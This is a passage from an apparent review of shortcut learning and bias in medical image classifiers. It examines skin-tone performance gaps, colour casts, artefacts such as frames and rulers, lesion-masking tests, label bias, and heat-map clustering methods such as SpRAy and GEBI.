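| Classifier | AUC, light | AUC, dark | Sensitivity, light | Sensitivity, dark | Specificity, light | Specificity, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
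| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% | 75% | 89% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% | 38% | 68% |
| Trained on HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 2% | 6% | 99% | 99% |

All three classifiers ranked lesions less accurately on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than chance. ModelDerm and DeepDerm also missed a much larger share of cancers on dark skin, and the difference was statistically significant. The classifier trained on HAM10000 labelled nearly everything benign at its original cut-off, so its sensitivity is of little use for judging the effect of skin tone.

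Daneshjou and colleagues checked other explanations for DeepDerm's worse performance on dark skin. Ratings of photo quality did not differ significantly between the two groups. DeepDerm was less accurate on images with ink marks or rulers, but these were less common in the photographs of dark skin, so they can't explain the worse performance.

The mix of diseases is a more serious problem. Although the two groups were matched, common diseases accounted for 42 of the 49 malignant lesions on light skin and only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. Leaving out the uncommon diseases removed ModelDerm's gap in AUC (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark). The gaps for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and the classifier trained on HAM10000 (0.75 and 0.62) remained, but these figures are imprecise because only 16 cancers on dark skin were left. Dermatologists who judged the same photographs also missed more cancers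 on dark skin.

Further training on some of the Stanford images closed the gap in AUC. DeepDerm then scored 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the other classifier scored 0.74 and 0.77. So the photographs of dark skin contained enough information for a classifier to do about as well on them as on photographs of light skin. However, the extra training also exposed the classifiers to less common diseases and to this clinic's style of photography, so the improvement doesn't prove that skin tone caused the original gap.

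None of these results shows that the classifiers used skin tone as a shortcut. On dark skin, ModelDerm and DeepDerm labelled fewer lesions malignant, which lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. A model would do this if it had learned to treat dark skin as a sign of a benign lesion, but it might also do this if it failed to recognise malignant features on skin unlike its training images. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test a classifier on the same lesion with different skin tones, for instance by recolouring the skin, as some developers do during training. The shortcut explanation is particularly doubtful for the classifier trained on HAM10000, because that dataset seems to contain no dark skin from which to learn the association.

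Groh and colleagues' results also suggest that a network does better on skin types closer to those it was trained on. When they trained one on a random 80% of Fitzpatrick 17k, its accuracy across 114 conditions showed no steady trend with skin type. It was 15.8% on type 1, 28.9% on type 5 and 15.5% on type 6. When they trained only on types 1 and 2, accuracy fell from 15.9% on type 3 to 9.0% on type 6. When they trained only on types 5 and 6, accuracy was higher on types 3 and 4 than on types 1 and 2.

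The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. It attributes the difference largely to unbalanced training data. Groh and colleagues' experiment is consistent with that explanation, but a pooled difference can't identify a cause by itself.

### Skin tone as a continuous quantity

All these comparisons sort people into groups, and the result can depend on where the boundaries fall. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) avoid this by treating skin tone as continuous. They calculate the ITA of every skin pixel in an image, which gives a distribution instead of a single number. They then measure how far this distribution is from a reference distribution. The distance is the average number of degrees the angles would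 have to shift to turn one into the other.

If p(z) is the probability that a classifier is right about an image at distance z, the disparity at that distance is

|p(z) − p(0)| / z

The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the classifier's results, then calculated the change in accuracy per degree of difference from the reference, separately for benign and malignant lesions. The curves rose and fell at different points along the scale, so averaging over a few broad groups could hide local differences.

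Paxton and colleagues also compared dividing skin tones into three groups with dividing them into six, using four types of network on HAM10000 and on BCN20000, a dermoscopic collection from Barcelona. With six groups instead of three, the gap in accuracy between groups grew on average from 10.4 to 16.6 percentage points, and the gap in sensitivity from 20.9 to 28.6.

Some of that growth may come from the arithmetic. If the six groups came from splitting the original three, each original group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its two parts. One part must be at least as accurate as the whole and the other no more accurate, so the gap between the best and worst groups can't shrink. Accuracy also varies more by chance in smaller groups, and Paxton and colleagues acknowledge that a few errors in small groups may have inflated one of their measures. The comparison shows that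 the number of groups affects the result, but the larger gaps may not reflect bias that the broader groups had hidden.

*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) takes a similar approach. It compares several measures of the distance between distributions and examines unfairness to individuals instead of groups.

A continuous scale solves the problem of boundaries, but lighting still affects it because it depends on the ITA. Paxton and colleagues note that the compilers of HAM10000 altered the colour and brightness of images. They argue that this matters little because their method uses differences between images rather than absolute values. But a dim lamp in one clinic also creates differences between images. Paxton and colleagues consider their results on BCN20000 more reliable.

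### A red cast in a melanoma classifier

The clearest evidence that a skin classifier relied on a colour cast comes from *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025). Dreyer and colleagues used WhyLesion-CLIP, a skin-lesion version of CLIP, which is a type of model that learns from images paired with text. The model turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions from the ISIC 2019 images.

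They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the visual features behind the classifier's answers. This is a network that splits an embedding into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 30,000 features, with at most 64 active in any image. They estimated how much switching off each active feature would change the classifier's output by multiplying the feature's strength by the rate at which the output changed with it. To find out what a feature represented, they looked at the images in which it was strongest.

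Two of the most influential features for the non-melanoma class corresponded to a red or pink tint in the background and contributed, on average, 4.9% and 2.8% of the output. The researchers did not have to suspect redness beforehand to find them. The finding fits the correlation between red colour and moles that Rane and colleagues reported. Dermatologists also mentioned colour balance when they compared pairs of generated images, a method described in a later section.

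To test whether the classifier relied on redness, Dreyer and colleagues doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum possible. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, which means the classifier missed about twice as many of them, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Balanced accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so a developer who looked at that figure alone could easily have missed the problem.

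Doubling the red values changes the lesion as well as the background. Light skin usually has a red value above half the maximum, so doubling also sets many pixels to the maximum and erases the differences in red between them. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the redder lesion or the missing detail rather than the background tint.

A second classifier helps to separate these effects. Dreyer and colleagues calculated the average difference between the embeddings of strongly and weakly red non-melanoma images. While training the second classifier, they added or subtracted a random fraction of this difference, up to a quarter, from the embeddings, which made redness a less reliable guide to the diagnosis. When they doubled the red in the test images, this classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the original. Both classifiers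 received the same altered images through the same CLIP model, so missing detail alone can't explain the difference. Most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy came from how it had learned to use redness.

After the new training, one of the two red features counted as evidence for melanoma instead of against it. Dreyer and colleagues point out that this could be medically valid, since some melanomas are red or pink, but only if the feature corresponds to redness in the lesion itself. The embedding summarises the whole image, so the feature's strength alone can't show whether the red comes from the lesion or the lighting.

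## What people find by looking, and what they miss

Dreyer and colleagues found the red cast with an automated search. In the older approach, manual inspection, people look through images, heat maps or a model's errors for anything that should not affect the diagnosis.

Barata, Marques and Celebi (2019), in *Deep Attention Model for the Hierarchical Diagnosis of Skin Lesions*, found a suspicious white reflection by looking at attention maps. They trained a network on 2,000 dermoscopic images from ISIC's 2017 competition. The network first classifies a lesion as melanocytic (formed from pigment-producing cells) or not, then labels it a melanoma, a mole or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a common harmless growth). At each step it gives every region of the image a weight, which sets how much that region counts, and an attention map shows these weights as a heat map. Attention weights are part of the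 network's own calculation, whereas researchers calculate an attribution map after the network has finished. Even so, a high weight doesn't show what information the network took from the region.

Some of the maps highlighted features that dermatologists also use, such as a red and white area in a melanoma. But for one keratosis that the network diagnosed correctly, the map highlighted a white reflection, and several other keratosis images contained the same artefact. Rane and colleagues reported a similar pattern for a later competition, where reflections correlated with benign keratosis.

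To check the effect, Barata and colleagues trained new networks on images cropped to a tight box around the lesion. They compared the best network for full images with the best one for cropped images on 600 test images:

| Diagnosis (test images) | Sensitivity, full | Sensitivity, cropped | Specificity, full | Specificity, cropped | AUC, full | AUC, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keratosis (90) | 67.8% | 61.1% | 92.1% | 97.2% | 0.912 | 0.932 |
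| Melanoma (117) | 65.8% | 73.5% | 88.6% | 83.8% | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| Mole (393) | 82.2% | 82.4% | 78.7% | 79.2% | 0.865 | 0.884 |

Barata and colleagues took the drop in keratosis sensitivity as a sign that the reflection had biased the network, but the other columns make this less certain. With cropping, the network recognised 55 of the 90 keratoses instead of 61, but it also wrongly labelled only about 14 other lesions as keratosis instead of about 40, so it diagnosed keratosis less often overall. Losing a shortcut could have this effect, since reflections on other lesions might have caused some of the false keratosis diagnoses, but a general shift in the balance between the three diagnoses could have it too. The melanoma results look like such a shift, with nine more melanomas found, about 23 more false alarms and almost no change in AUC.

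If reflections had helped the network rank keratoses above other lesions, removing them should have lowered the keratosis AUC, but it rose. The closer view of the lesion may have raised the AUC by more than losing the reflections lowered it. The crop also removed everything else around the lesion and kept any reflection on the lesion itself, so it was a poor test of the reflection alone. Painting over the reflection and rerunning the same network, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches, would have been a more direct test.

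### What the paper shows about frames and skin tone

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) credit Barata and colleagues with finding more than they did. In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, they write that Barata and colleagues concluded from a manual analysis that the model might be sensitive to black frames, skin tone and white reflections.

Of these, Barata and colleagues report only the reflection. They do not mention black frames. Their maps for the melanocytic decision highlighted the surrounding skin as well as the lesion, but a network can use the skin around a lesion without responding to skin tone. They had also normalised the colours of all the images before training, using the colour constancy method from their 2015 paper. They mention sensitivity to skin colour only when describing another group's network.

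Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, describe the work more cautiously, saying that the maps identified clinically relevant regions and "biasing features". They credit a 2018 study by Van Molle and colleagues with showing that reflections, gel and rulers influenced a network.

### Dark corners in a heat map

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from moles in HAM10000. The networks had the same basic design but different settings and samples of the training images. Their average AUC was 0.85.

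The researchers examined a random selection of the networks with two kinds of attribution map. Grad-CAM takes the visual patterns that a network's last convolutional layer detects, weights each by how strongly the diagnosis depends on it, and adds them together. Kernel SHAP hides many combinations of image regions and estimates how much each region contributes on average.

Two networks had the same AUC of 0.85, but one correctly classified a melanoma with 99.9% confidence while the other classified it as a mole with 99.6% confidence. The second network's heat maps highlighted the dark corners of the picture, and Young and colleagues concluded that it had learned to use them. That is plausible, but they did not remove the corners and run the network again, so the evidence is still limited to heat maps of one image.

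More generally, they found that equally accurate networks can base their predictions on different features. Across three networks with the same AUC, the maps differed by an average of 20% on a standard measure of image similarity. A developer who finds no problem in one network therefore can't assume that a retrained version will also be free of problems.

Most of the maps were hard to interpret. In one case, Grad-CAM highlighted almost the whole lesion, so it was unclear whether the network had used the pigment pattern, a reflection or something else. Young and colleagues argue that a map centred on the lesion should not count as evidence of sound reasoning, but that a map clearly centred on something irrelevant could be a reason to ignore that prediction.

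They also expected visual screening to become impractical for large test sets. Their test set had only 400 images, but examining all of them for all 30 networks would have meant looking at 12,000 maps of each kind.

### Labelling artefacts by hand

A heat map describes one network's response to one image. To find out whether an artefact is a confound in the data, someone has to count how often it appears with each diagnosis.

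Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, did this for 2,000 real ISIC images, half benign and half malignant, and for 4,000 computer-generated ones. The person who labelled them had worked with the ISIC collection and its biases for more than four years. At ten seconds per image, labelling all 6,000 would take nearly 17 hours. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues later labelled another 2,000 real images and combined the results:

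| Artefact | Benign images | Malignant images | Malignant rate divided by benign rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| Ruler | 21.1% | 29.3% | 1.4 |
| Hair | 47.9% | 43.4% | 0.9 |
| Other | 21.3% | 40.9% | 1.9 |
| None | 26.9% | 13.4% | 0.5 |

The counts by Wegley and colleagues showed that frames are common but did not separate them by diagnosis. These counts do, and they show that frames were a strong confound in the labelled images and rulers a weaker one. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues write that rulers go with benign lesions, but their own counts show that rulers go with malignant ones, which agrees with the other evidence.

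A weakness of this method is its "other" category, which combines ink, patches, reflections, gel, air bubbles, dates and dust. Coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions in the archive images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, while clinicians tend to draw ink around suspicious lesions. Combining them can partly cancel out the two associations. The researchers chose their categories from earlier publications, so a previously undescribed artefact would also have ended up under "other", where its link to a diagnosis would be easy to miss.

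A second person labelled a small sample to check the results. Average agreement was above 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for rulers and lowest for "other".

A kappa of 0.7 still leaves a good deal of disagreement. Suppose two people each mark frames on 16% of the images, about the overall rate in the table. By chance alone they would agree on 73% of the images, because most images have no frame. With a kappa of 0.7 they agree on 92% and disagree on 8%, half as many images as each of them marked. Random labelling errors usually make a link between an artefact and the diagnosis look weaker than it is. If the person labelling knows the diagnosis and looks harder for artefacts on malignant lesions, the errors could create a false link.

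Other groups have published hand-made labels. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) provides them for seven artefacts in two widely used collections, with separate categories for ink, patches, gel borders and gel bubbles. Buler, Buler and colleagues (2026), in *A Holistic Approach to Multi-Modal Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, released 57,630 labels for ISIC's 2018 competition images and found that artefact frequency differed significantly between diagnoses. Such labels save later researchers a lot of work, but only for the artefacts and images they cover. Mikołajczyk-Bareła (2023), in *Data augmentation and explainability for bias discovery and mitigation in deep learning*, calls examining a skin dataset manually "laborious" and offers computer clustering as an alternative.

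### Hiding the lesion

Researchers can test for confounds without knowing what they might be, by hiding the part of the image that contains the disease. If a network can still make the diagnosis, it must be getting information from somewhere else.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, did this in three steps on images from ISIC and from a teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy:

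1. They blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible.
2. They covered the lesion with a black rectangle, which hid the outline but still showed the approximate size.
3. They enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299. This covered about 70% of the picture when the lesion was in the middle.

At each step, Bissoto and colleagues trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on other images altered in the same way. According to Mikołajczyk and colleagues' 2020 paper, the AUC was above 0.73 with the lesion blacked out, only about 0.10 lower than with the original images. It was almost the same with the rectangles. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues also trained a network on completely black images, which gave an AUC of 0.50, as expected.

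The researchers note that even with 70% of the picture covered, the networks beat the AUC of 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists reached with the lesions visible. But the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at diagnosis.

Bissoto and colleagues blamed artefacts and other biases in the datasets, and left the exact causes for later work. Artefacts are a likely explanation but not the only possible one. The surrounding skin can show sun damage or signs of age, which are related to the risk of skin cancer. Some information about size may also have remained after the third step, because lesions too large for the standard rectangle got a larger one, and melanomas tend to be larger than moles.

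The test shows that information about the diagnosis is present outside the lesion. It doesn't show that an ordinary classifier, trained on whole images, relies on that information. The networks in the test had to use the surroundings because they were never shown a lesion.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing reliance in *Mask of truth* by also training networks on whole images and then testing them on masked ones. They used chest X-rays from PadChest, a large Spanish collection, and covered five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

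For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. On the lung-only images, they scored close to chance or below it for three conditions. Some of that failure may have occurred because masked images look different from whole X-rays. Some conditions also leave visible signs outside the lungs, and the heart, for example, was still visible in the images with only the lungs removed.

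They therefore also used a rectangular mask that removed much more of the chest. Networks trained on these images still reached AUCs of at least 0.74 for every condition. Simple models based on the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray did worse, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.77 across conditions, so these three facts did not account for all the information left in the images.

To test whether a person could see the same clues, the researchers showed 75 X-rays with different kinds of masking to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The test was small and had only one reader, but the difference between the resident and the networks is large.

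The networks trained on images without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on X-rays from another collection, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to PadChest. But when Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on ISIC and tested them on the Atlas, the networks still did better than chance with the lesions hidden, so the two skin collections may share some confounds.

A model can also pass this kind of test and still have a problem. Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors check these for glaucoma by looking at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. With the disc hidden, the AUC was 0.58 with a close-fitting mask and 0.44 with a rectangle, both near chance. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78. A model that uses the disc should produce results like these.

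The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images. The AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0, so the network apparently treated a larger disc as a sign of glaucoma. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre, because the size of the disc alone does not indicate the disease. The enlargement also exposed a thin ring of tissue around the disc, which could have contributed to the rise in AUC. In either case, hiding the disc could not have revealed the problem, because the misleading feature was in the medically relevant part of the image. For the same reason, a skin classifier that relied on a reflection or ink on the lesion could pass a test that hides the lesion.

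Sourget and colleagues conclude that their method only measures the risk of shortcut learning. A bad result is a reason to look further, but researchers have to find the cause by other means.

### How many images a person has to see

If the cause is a rare artefact, a person may have to look at a great many images to notice that it goes with a diagnosis. The plasters in the ISIC 2019 images are an example. The labels used by Rane and colleagues mark 184 of them in 25,331 images, or 0.73%. The chance that a random sample of 200 images contains at least one plaster is

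1 − (1 − 184/25,331)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77

A careful person who looks at 200 images has a 77% chance of seeing at least one plaster. But a sample that size contains only about 1.5 on average, and the chance of seeing three or more is 18%.

One or two plasters are too few to reveal a link with the diagnosis. Suppose that 18% of the images are melanomas and that plasters never appear beside a melanoma, the strongest possible link. Seeing two plasters beside other lesions would give no reason for suspicion, because any two images have a 67% chance of both showing other lesions (0.82 × 0.82). It would take 16 plasters, all beside other lesions, to bring that chance below 5%, and a person would have to look at about 2,200 images on average to find that many.

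The opposite link, with every plaster beside a melanoma, would be easier to notice, because two plasters would have only a 3% chance of both appearing beside melanomas by coincidence. Random browsing is therefore better at revealing artefacts linked to a rare diagnosis than those linked to a common one. It would be a poor way to find a shortcut for benign lesions, such as the coloured patches, if the patches were as rare as these plasters.

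Looking at equal numbers of benign and malignant images helps people find common artefacts. At the rates that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues found, 100 benign images would contain about 5 frames and 100 malignant images about 26, a difference that most people would notice. The counts for rulers would be about 21 and 29, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five if rulers had no link with the diagnosis.

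These calculations assume that the person checks for only one artefact, notices it every time and counts it accurately. Someone who checks 20 unrelated features and accepts any link that would appear by chance less than 5% of the time should expect about one false discovery.

### Signals that people cannot see

Looking at more images doesn't help if people can't see the signal. In the best-known example, networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally regard as nearly impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including some from hospitals whose images weren't used in training.

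The researchers tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses in the patients' records gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference.

They could not find the signal in any one place either. They divided chest X-rays into nine squares, and removing any one of them hardly affected the result. When they blocked out the areas highlighted in heat maps, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. The networks still did well when they filtered out the larger structures and left only fine texture. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise these filtered images as X-rays. For that version, five radiologists also reviewed the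 heat maps and found no region that consistently explained the predictions.

If a diagnostic model used race as a shortcut, a radiologist inspecting the same images would have no way to notice. Gichoya and colleagues did not show that diagnostic models do this. The earlier version reports that a probe could identify Black patients from a disease-detecting network with an AUC of 0.86, but Glocker and colleagues showed that a successful probe doesn't mean the network uses that information to diagnose disease.

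Some invisible signals may have ordinary causes. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar experiment with heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex well but race less accurately. The race predictions did not carry over well to another institution and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups in the data.

People can see skin tone in a skin photograph, but they can't necessarily see traces of the camera or of the clinic's image processing. Sourget and colleagues make a similar point about scanners, which can leave characteristic noise across the whole picture. A heat map may not reveal this noise, just as it may not reveal a colour cast. The MoleMax images in HAM10000 could contain such a trace.

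### Expert labels that vary with skin tone

Erythema, the redness that comes with inflammation, stands out less on dark skin and can look purple or dusky instead of red. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this affects SkinCon, a widely used set of labels for 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick 17k. The labels record whether each of 48 visible signs, such as erythema, scale and plaque, is present.

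Some diseases are redder than others, and the mix of diseases differs between skin tones. The researchers therefore compared light and dark skin within each disease, using the model

log-odds that the label is present = baseline for the disease + β · D

where D is 1 for dark skin (types V and VI) and 0 for light skin (types I and II). The quantity e^β is the odds ratio. A value of 1 means that the label is equally common on both within the same disease, and a value below 1 means that it is less common on dark skin.

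After removing near-duplicate images, they found an odds ratio of 0.17 for erythema on dark skin compared with light skin, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.23. If annotators marked erythema on 60% of the light-skin images of some disease, this ratio would imply that they marked it on about 20% of the dark-skin images. They marked darkened and lightened patches of skin more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Papules (small bumps) and scale, which people can recognise without relying on colour, showed no clear difference. The pattern held with a second set of skin type labels.

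Li and colleagues could not confirm the obvious explanation, that annotators overlooked redness (erythema) on dark skin. They compared SkinCon's labels with dermatologist-checked captions for the same photographs. If SkinCon's annotators had missed more erythema on dark skin, the captions should have mentioned it more often for dark-skin images that SkinCon labelled as free of it. They did not, but only 109 images were suitable for this comparison, and the dermatologists might have missed the same signs. Images of the same disease can also differ in stage, treatment or lighting. The differences in pigmentation may be partly real, because inflammation more often leaves dark patches on darker skin.

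A model trained on the SkinCon labels reproduced the pattern. Its predictions on new images had an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema, although the researchers did not give it the patients' skin types. They then tried three automatic methods for finding wrong labels. The methods had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65 at picking out images whose captions mentioned erythema that SkinCon had marked as absent. Using only how common erythema was in each disease gave an AUC of 0.72. All three methods depended on a model trained on the same labels, which may have learned the annotators' omissions as if they were correct.

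Researchers often use expert labels to decide what a model has responded to. If experts under-report redness on dark skin, a researcher could underestimate how much a model relies on redness there, or could mistake a difference in labelling for a difference in the disease. Examining patients in person would be a better check than collecting more labels from the same photographs, which might not help.

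### Judging whether a pattern is medically valid

People do better at deciding whether a pattern, once found, is a legitimate sign of disease. Counts can show that a feature often occurs with a diagnosis, and heat maps can show that a network responds to it, but the decision requires medical knowledge that neither contains.

In chest X-rays, Sourget and colleagues' heat maps for the diagnosis of an enlarged heart highlighted a pacemaker in one image and the heart in another. Both correlate with the diagnosis, so a program that looked only for correlations would have no reason to treat them differently. A doctor knows that the size of the heart is the condition itself, whereas a pacemaker is a treatment that some of these patients have received. Spotting the problem with the optic disc takes more specialised knowledge, because the network was using the right part of the eye and only someone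 who knows how doctors diagnose glaucoma would object to its use of the disc's size.

Medical knowledge can also suggest that a model's errors don't come from a confound. Of the 400 test images that Young and colleagues used, 17 were misclassified by at least 25 of their 30 networks. A confound could cause such shared errors, but these lesions were probably just difficult, since three primary care doctors got only four, five and six of the 17 right. All 30 networks called one of the moles a melanoma. It had more than one type of pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), which can be a real sign of melanoma, so the mistake may have had a medically reasonable cause.

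Such judgements depend on people seeing the right evidence. Later user studies tested how well people recognise a shortcut from explanations of a model's output.

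## Grouping images by what the model responded to

People who read heat maps one at a time have to remember a detail from one image to notice it in the next. A program can compare thousands of maps and group similar ones, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. If a network diagnosed most melanomas from the lesion but some from a black frame, the maps for the framed images should resemble each other and end up in the same group.

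Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a method of this kind, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. SpRAy handles one class of images at a time, in five steps:

1. Make an attribution map for each image.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size and normalise them, so that they can be compared.
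3. Sort the maps into groups with spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigengap, explained below, to judge how many distinct groups there are.
5. Have a person look at the groups and decide whether any of them depends on something irrelevant.

### From heat maps to clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts with the network's output score for a class and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its score among the neurons that feed into it:

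R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

Here R_j is the score of neuron j, and z_ij is how much neuron i contributed to neuron j. If a neuron has a score of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The final pixel scores add up to the original output. The researchers then laid a 20 by 20 grid over each map and added up the scores in each square, though grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

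Spectral clustering links each map to the few maps most like it, then divides the maps into clusters with many links inside each and few between them. Two maps that don't look much alike can be in the same cluster if a chain of similar maps connects them.

To count the clusters, the program builds a table W of the links between maps and a table D of how many links each map has. It then calculates the eigenvalues of L = D − W, which describe how well connected the maps are. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four maps form two separate linked pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now zero, but the jump after the second, called the eigengap, still suggests two groups. When groups overlap heavily,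 the jump disappears and someone has to judge how many groups there are.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on a collection of everyday photographs. They compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier that recognised horses almost as well (an average precision of 80.5%, against 81.6% for the network). The network's maps for horse photographs formed a single group, but the older classifier's maps formed four. One group showed horses and riders, another showed hurdles, and the other two showed a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled it a horse. Clustering the photographs themselves produced only one group, so the tag formed separate groups only in the older classifier's maps.

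The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at heat maps. SpRAy also led them to a shortcut they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make the photographs square, which was usually plain blue sky in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Although this is a single case, it is good evidence that sorting heat maps can reveal shortcuts people overlook.

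The copyright tag formed two groups because it sat in a different place in portrait and landscape photographs. In dermatology, a single type of artefact could split into many groups, since a ruler can lie along any edge of the picture at any angle. The method is better suited to images with a fixed layout. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) describes applying SpRAy to brain scans and averaging the heat maps in each group. An average is easy to read when every scan shows the same structures in roughly the same place, but in skin photographs it would blur most artefacts.

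### Ranking the groups

When a dataset has many classes, people need a quicker way to decide which groups to look at. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) scored each class by how far apart its groups are relative to the spread within them. They used the score on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and checked 103 of them by eye. A high score was a good indicator that a class contained a suspicious group, but some of the lowest-scoring classes contained one too.

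The suspicious group was not always the most distinct one. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct of the 32 groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained pictures of men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't be used to identify them.

Anders and colleagues also tested SpRAy on a colour confound. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit. SpRAy's score was clearly raised for six of the ten networks. It was close to zero for the network trained with coloured 8s, even though that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. The researchers made the test easier by keeping separate attribution scores for red, green and blue, which people often add together to draw a heat map. A colour cast in skin photographs would probably be harder to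 find, because it is subtler than a brightly coloured digit.

Another of their experiments shows why it is hard to find a confound by looking for odd images. They added a small grey patch to some training pictures and searched the network's activations for outliers. The search found the patched pictures perfectly (AUC 1.0) when they showed other objects but were labelled "aeroplane", but it did barely better than chance when the patch was on a quarter of the real aeroplanes. A melanoma with a ruler beside it is like the second case, because it still looks like a melanoma.

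### Clustering the image together with its map

A heat map shows where in an image a network responded, but not what was there. Mikołajczyk and colleagues point out that a ruler and an unusual structure in a lesion could produce similar maps if both were near the bottom of the picture. So in their 2020 paper they changed SpRAy to compare the images as well as the maps, and called the new method Global Explanations for Bias Identification (GEBI).

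GEBI also replaces the shrinking step with Isomap. Most close-ups of lesions look alike once they are very small, because the fine structures disappear and the general colours remain. Isomap links each item to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two items along those links. It then describes each item with a few numbers that preserve these distances as well as possible. Mikołajczyk and colleagues reduced each image to 10 numbers and each map to 20, joined them into a list of 30, and clustered the lists.

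They tried this on a skin lesion network with an AUC of 0.87 and found four clusters:

- dark lesions with a clear border
- textured lesions with many visible structures
- images with round or rectangular black frames
- light-coloured lesions, very often with a ruler, and sometimes with a single hair or blue markings

They also clustered the maps and the images separately, each time asking for four groups:

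| Clustered | Reduced by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Shrinking | Two main groups, plus groups of 14 and 4 images |
| Images | Shrinking | Nearly all images in one group |
| Maps | Isomap | Four groups of similar size, with black frames in all of them |
| Images | Isomap | Groups based mostly on colour |
| Images and maps | Isomap | Black frames in one group and most of the rulers in another |

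The comparison suggests that neither the maps nor the images were enough alone. However, it relies on visual inspection of the groups, and Mikołajczyk and colleagues showed only the first 15 images from each. Without a count of how many framed images were outside the frame group, or how many unframed ones were in it, it is hard to say how well the method separated framed from unframed images.

People also made many of the decisions. The researchers tried seven clustering methods and preferred the results of two. They chose four groups with the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding another group stops making the groups much tighter, and that point is often a matter of opinion. They then named the groups. Images in the fourth shared both rulers and light-coloured lesions, and either could have brought them together, but someone who expected to find artefacts would naturally pick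 out the ruler. When the researchers later added artefacts to other images, frames changed the network's predictions far more than rulers did, so a visible group was a poor guide to how much the network relied on what its images had in common.

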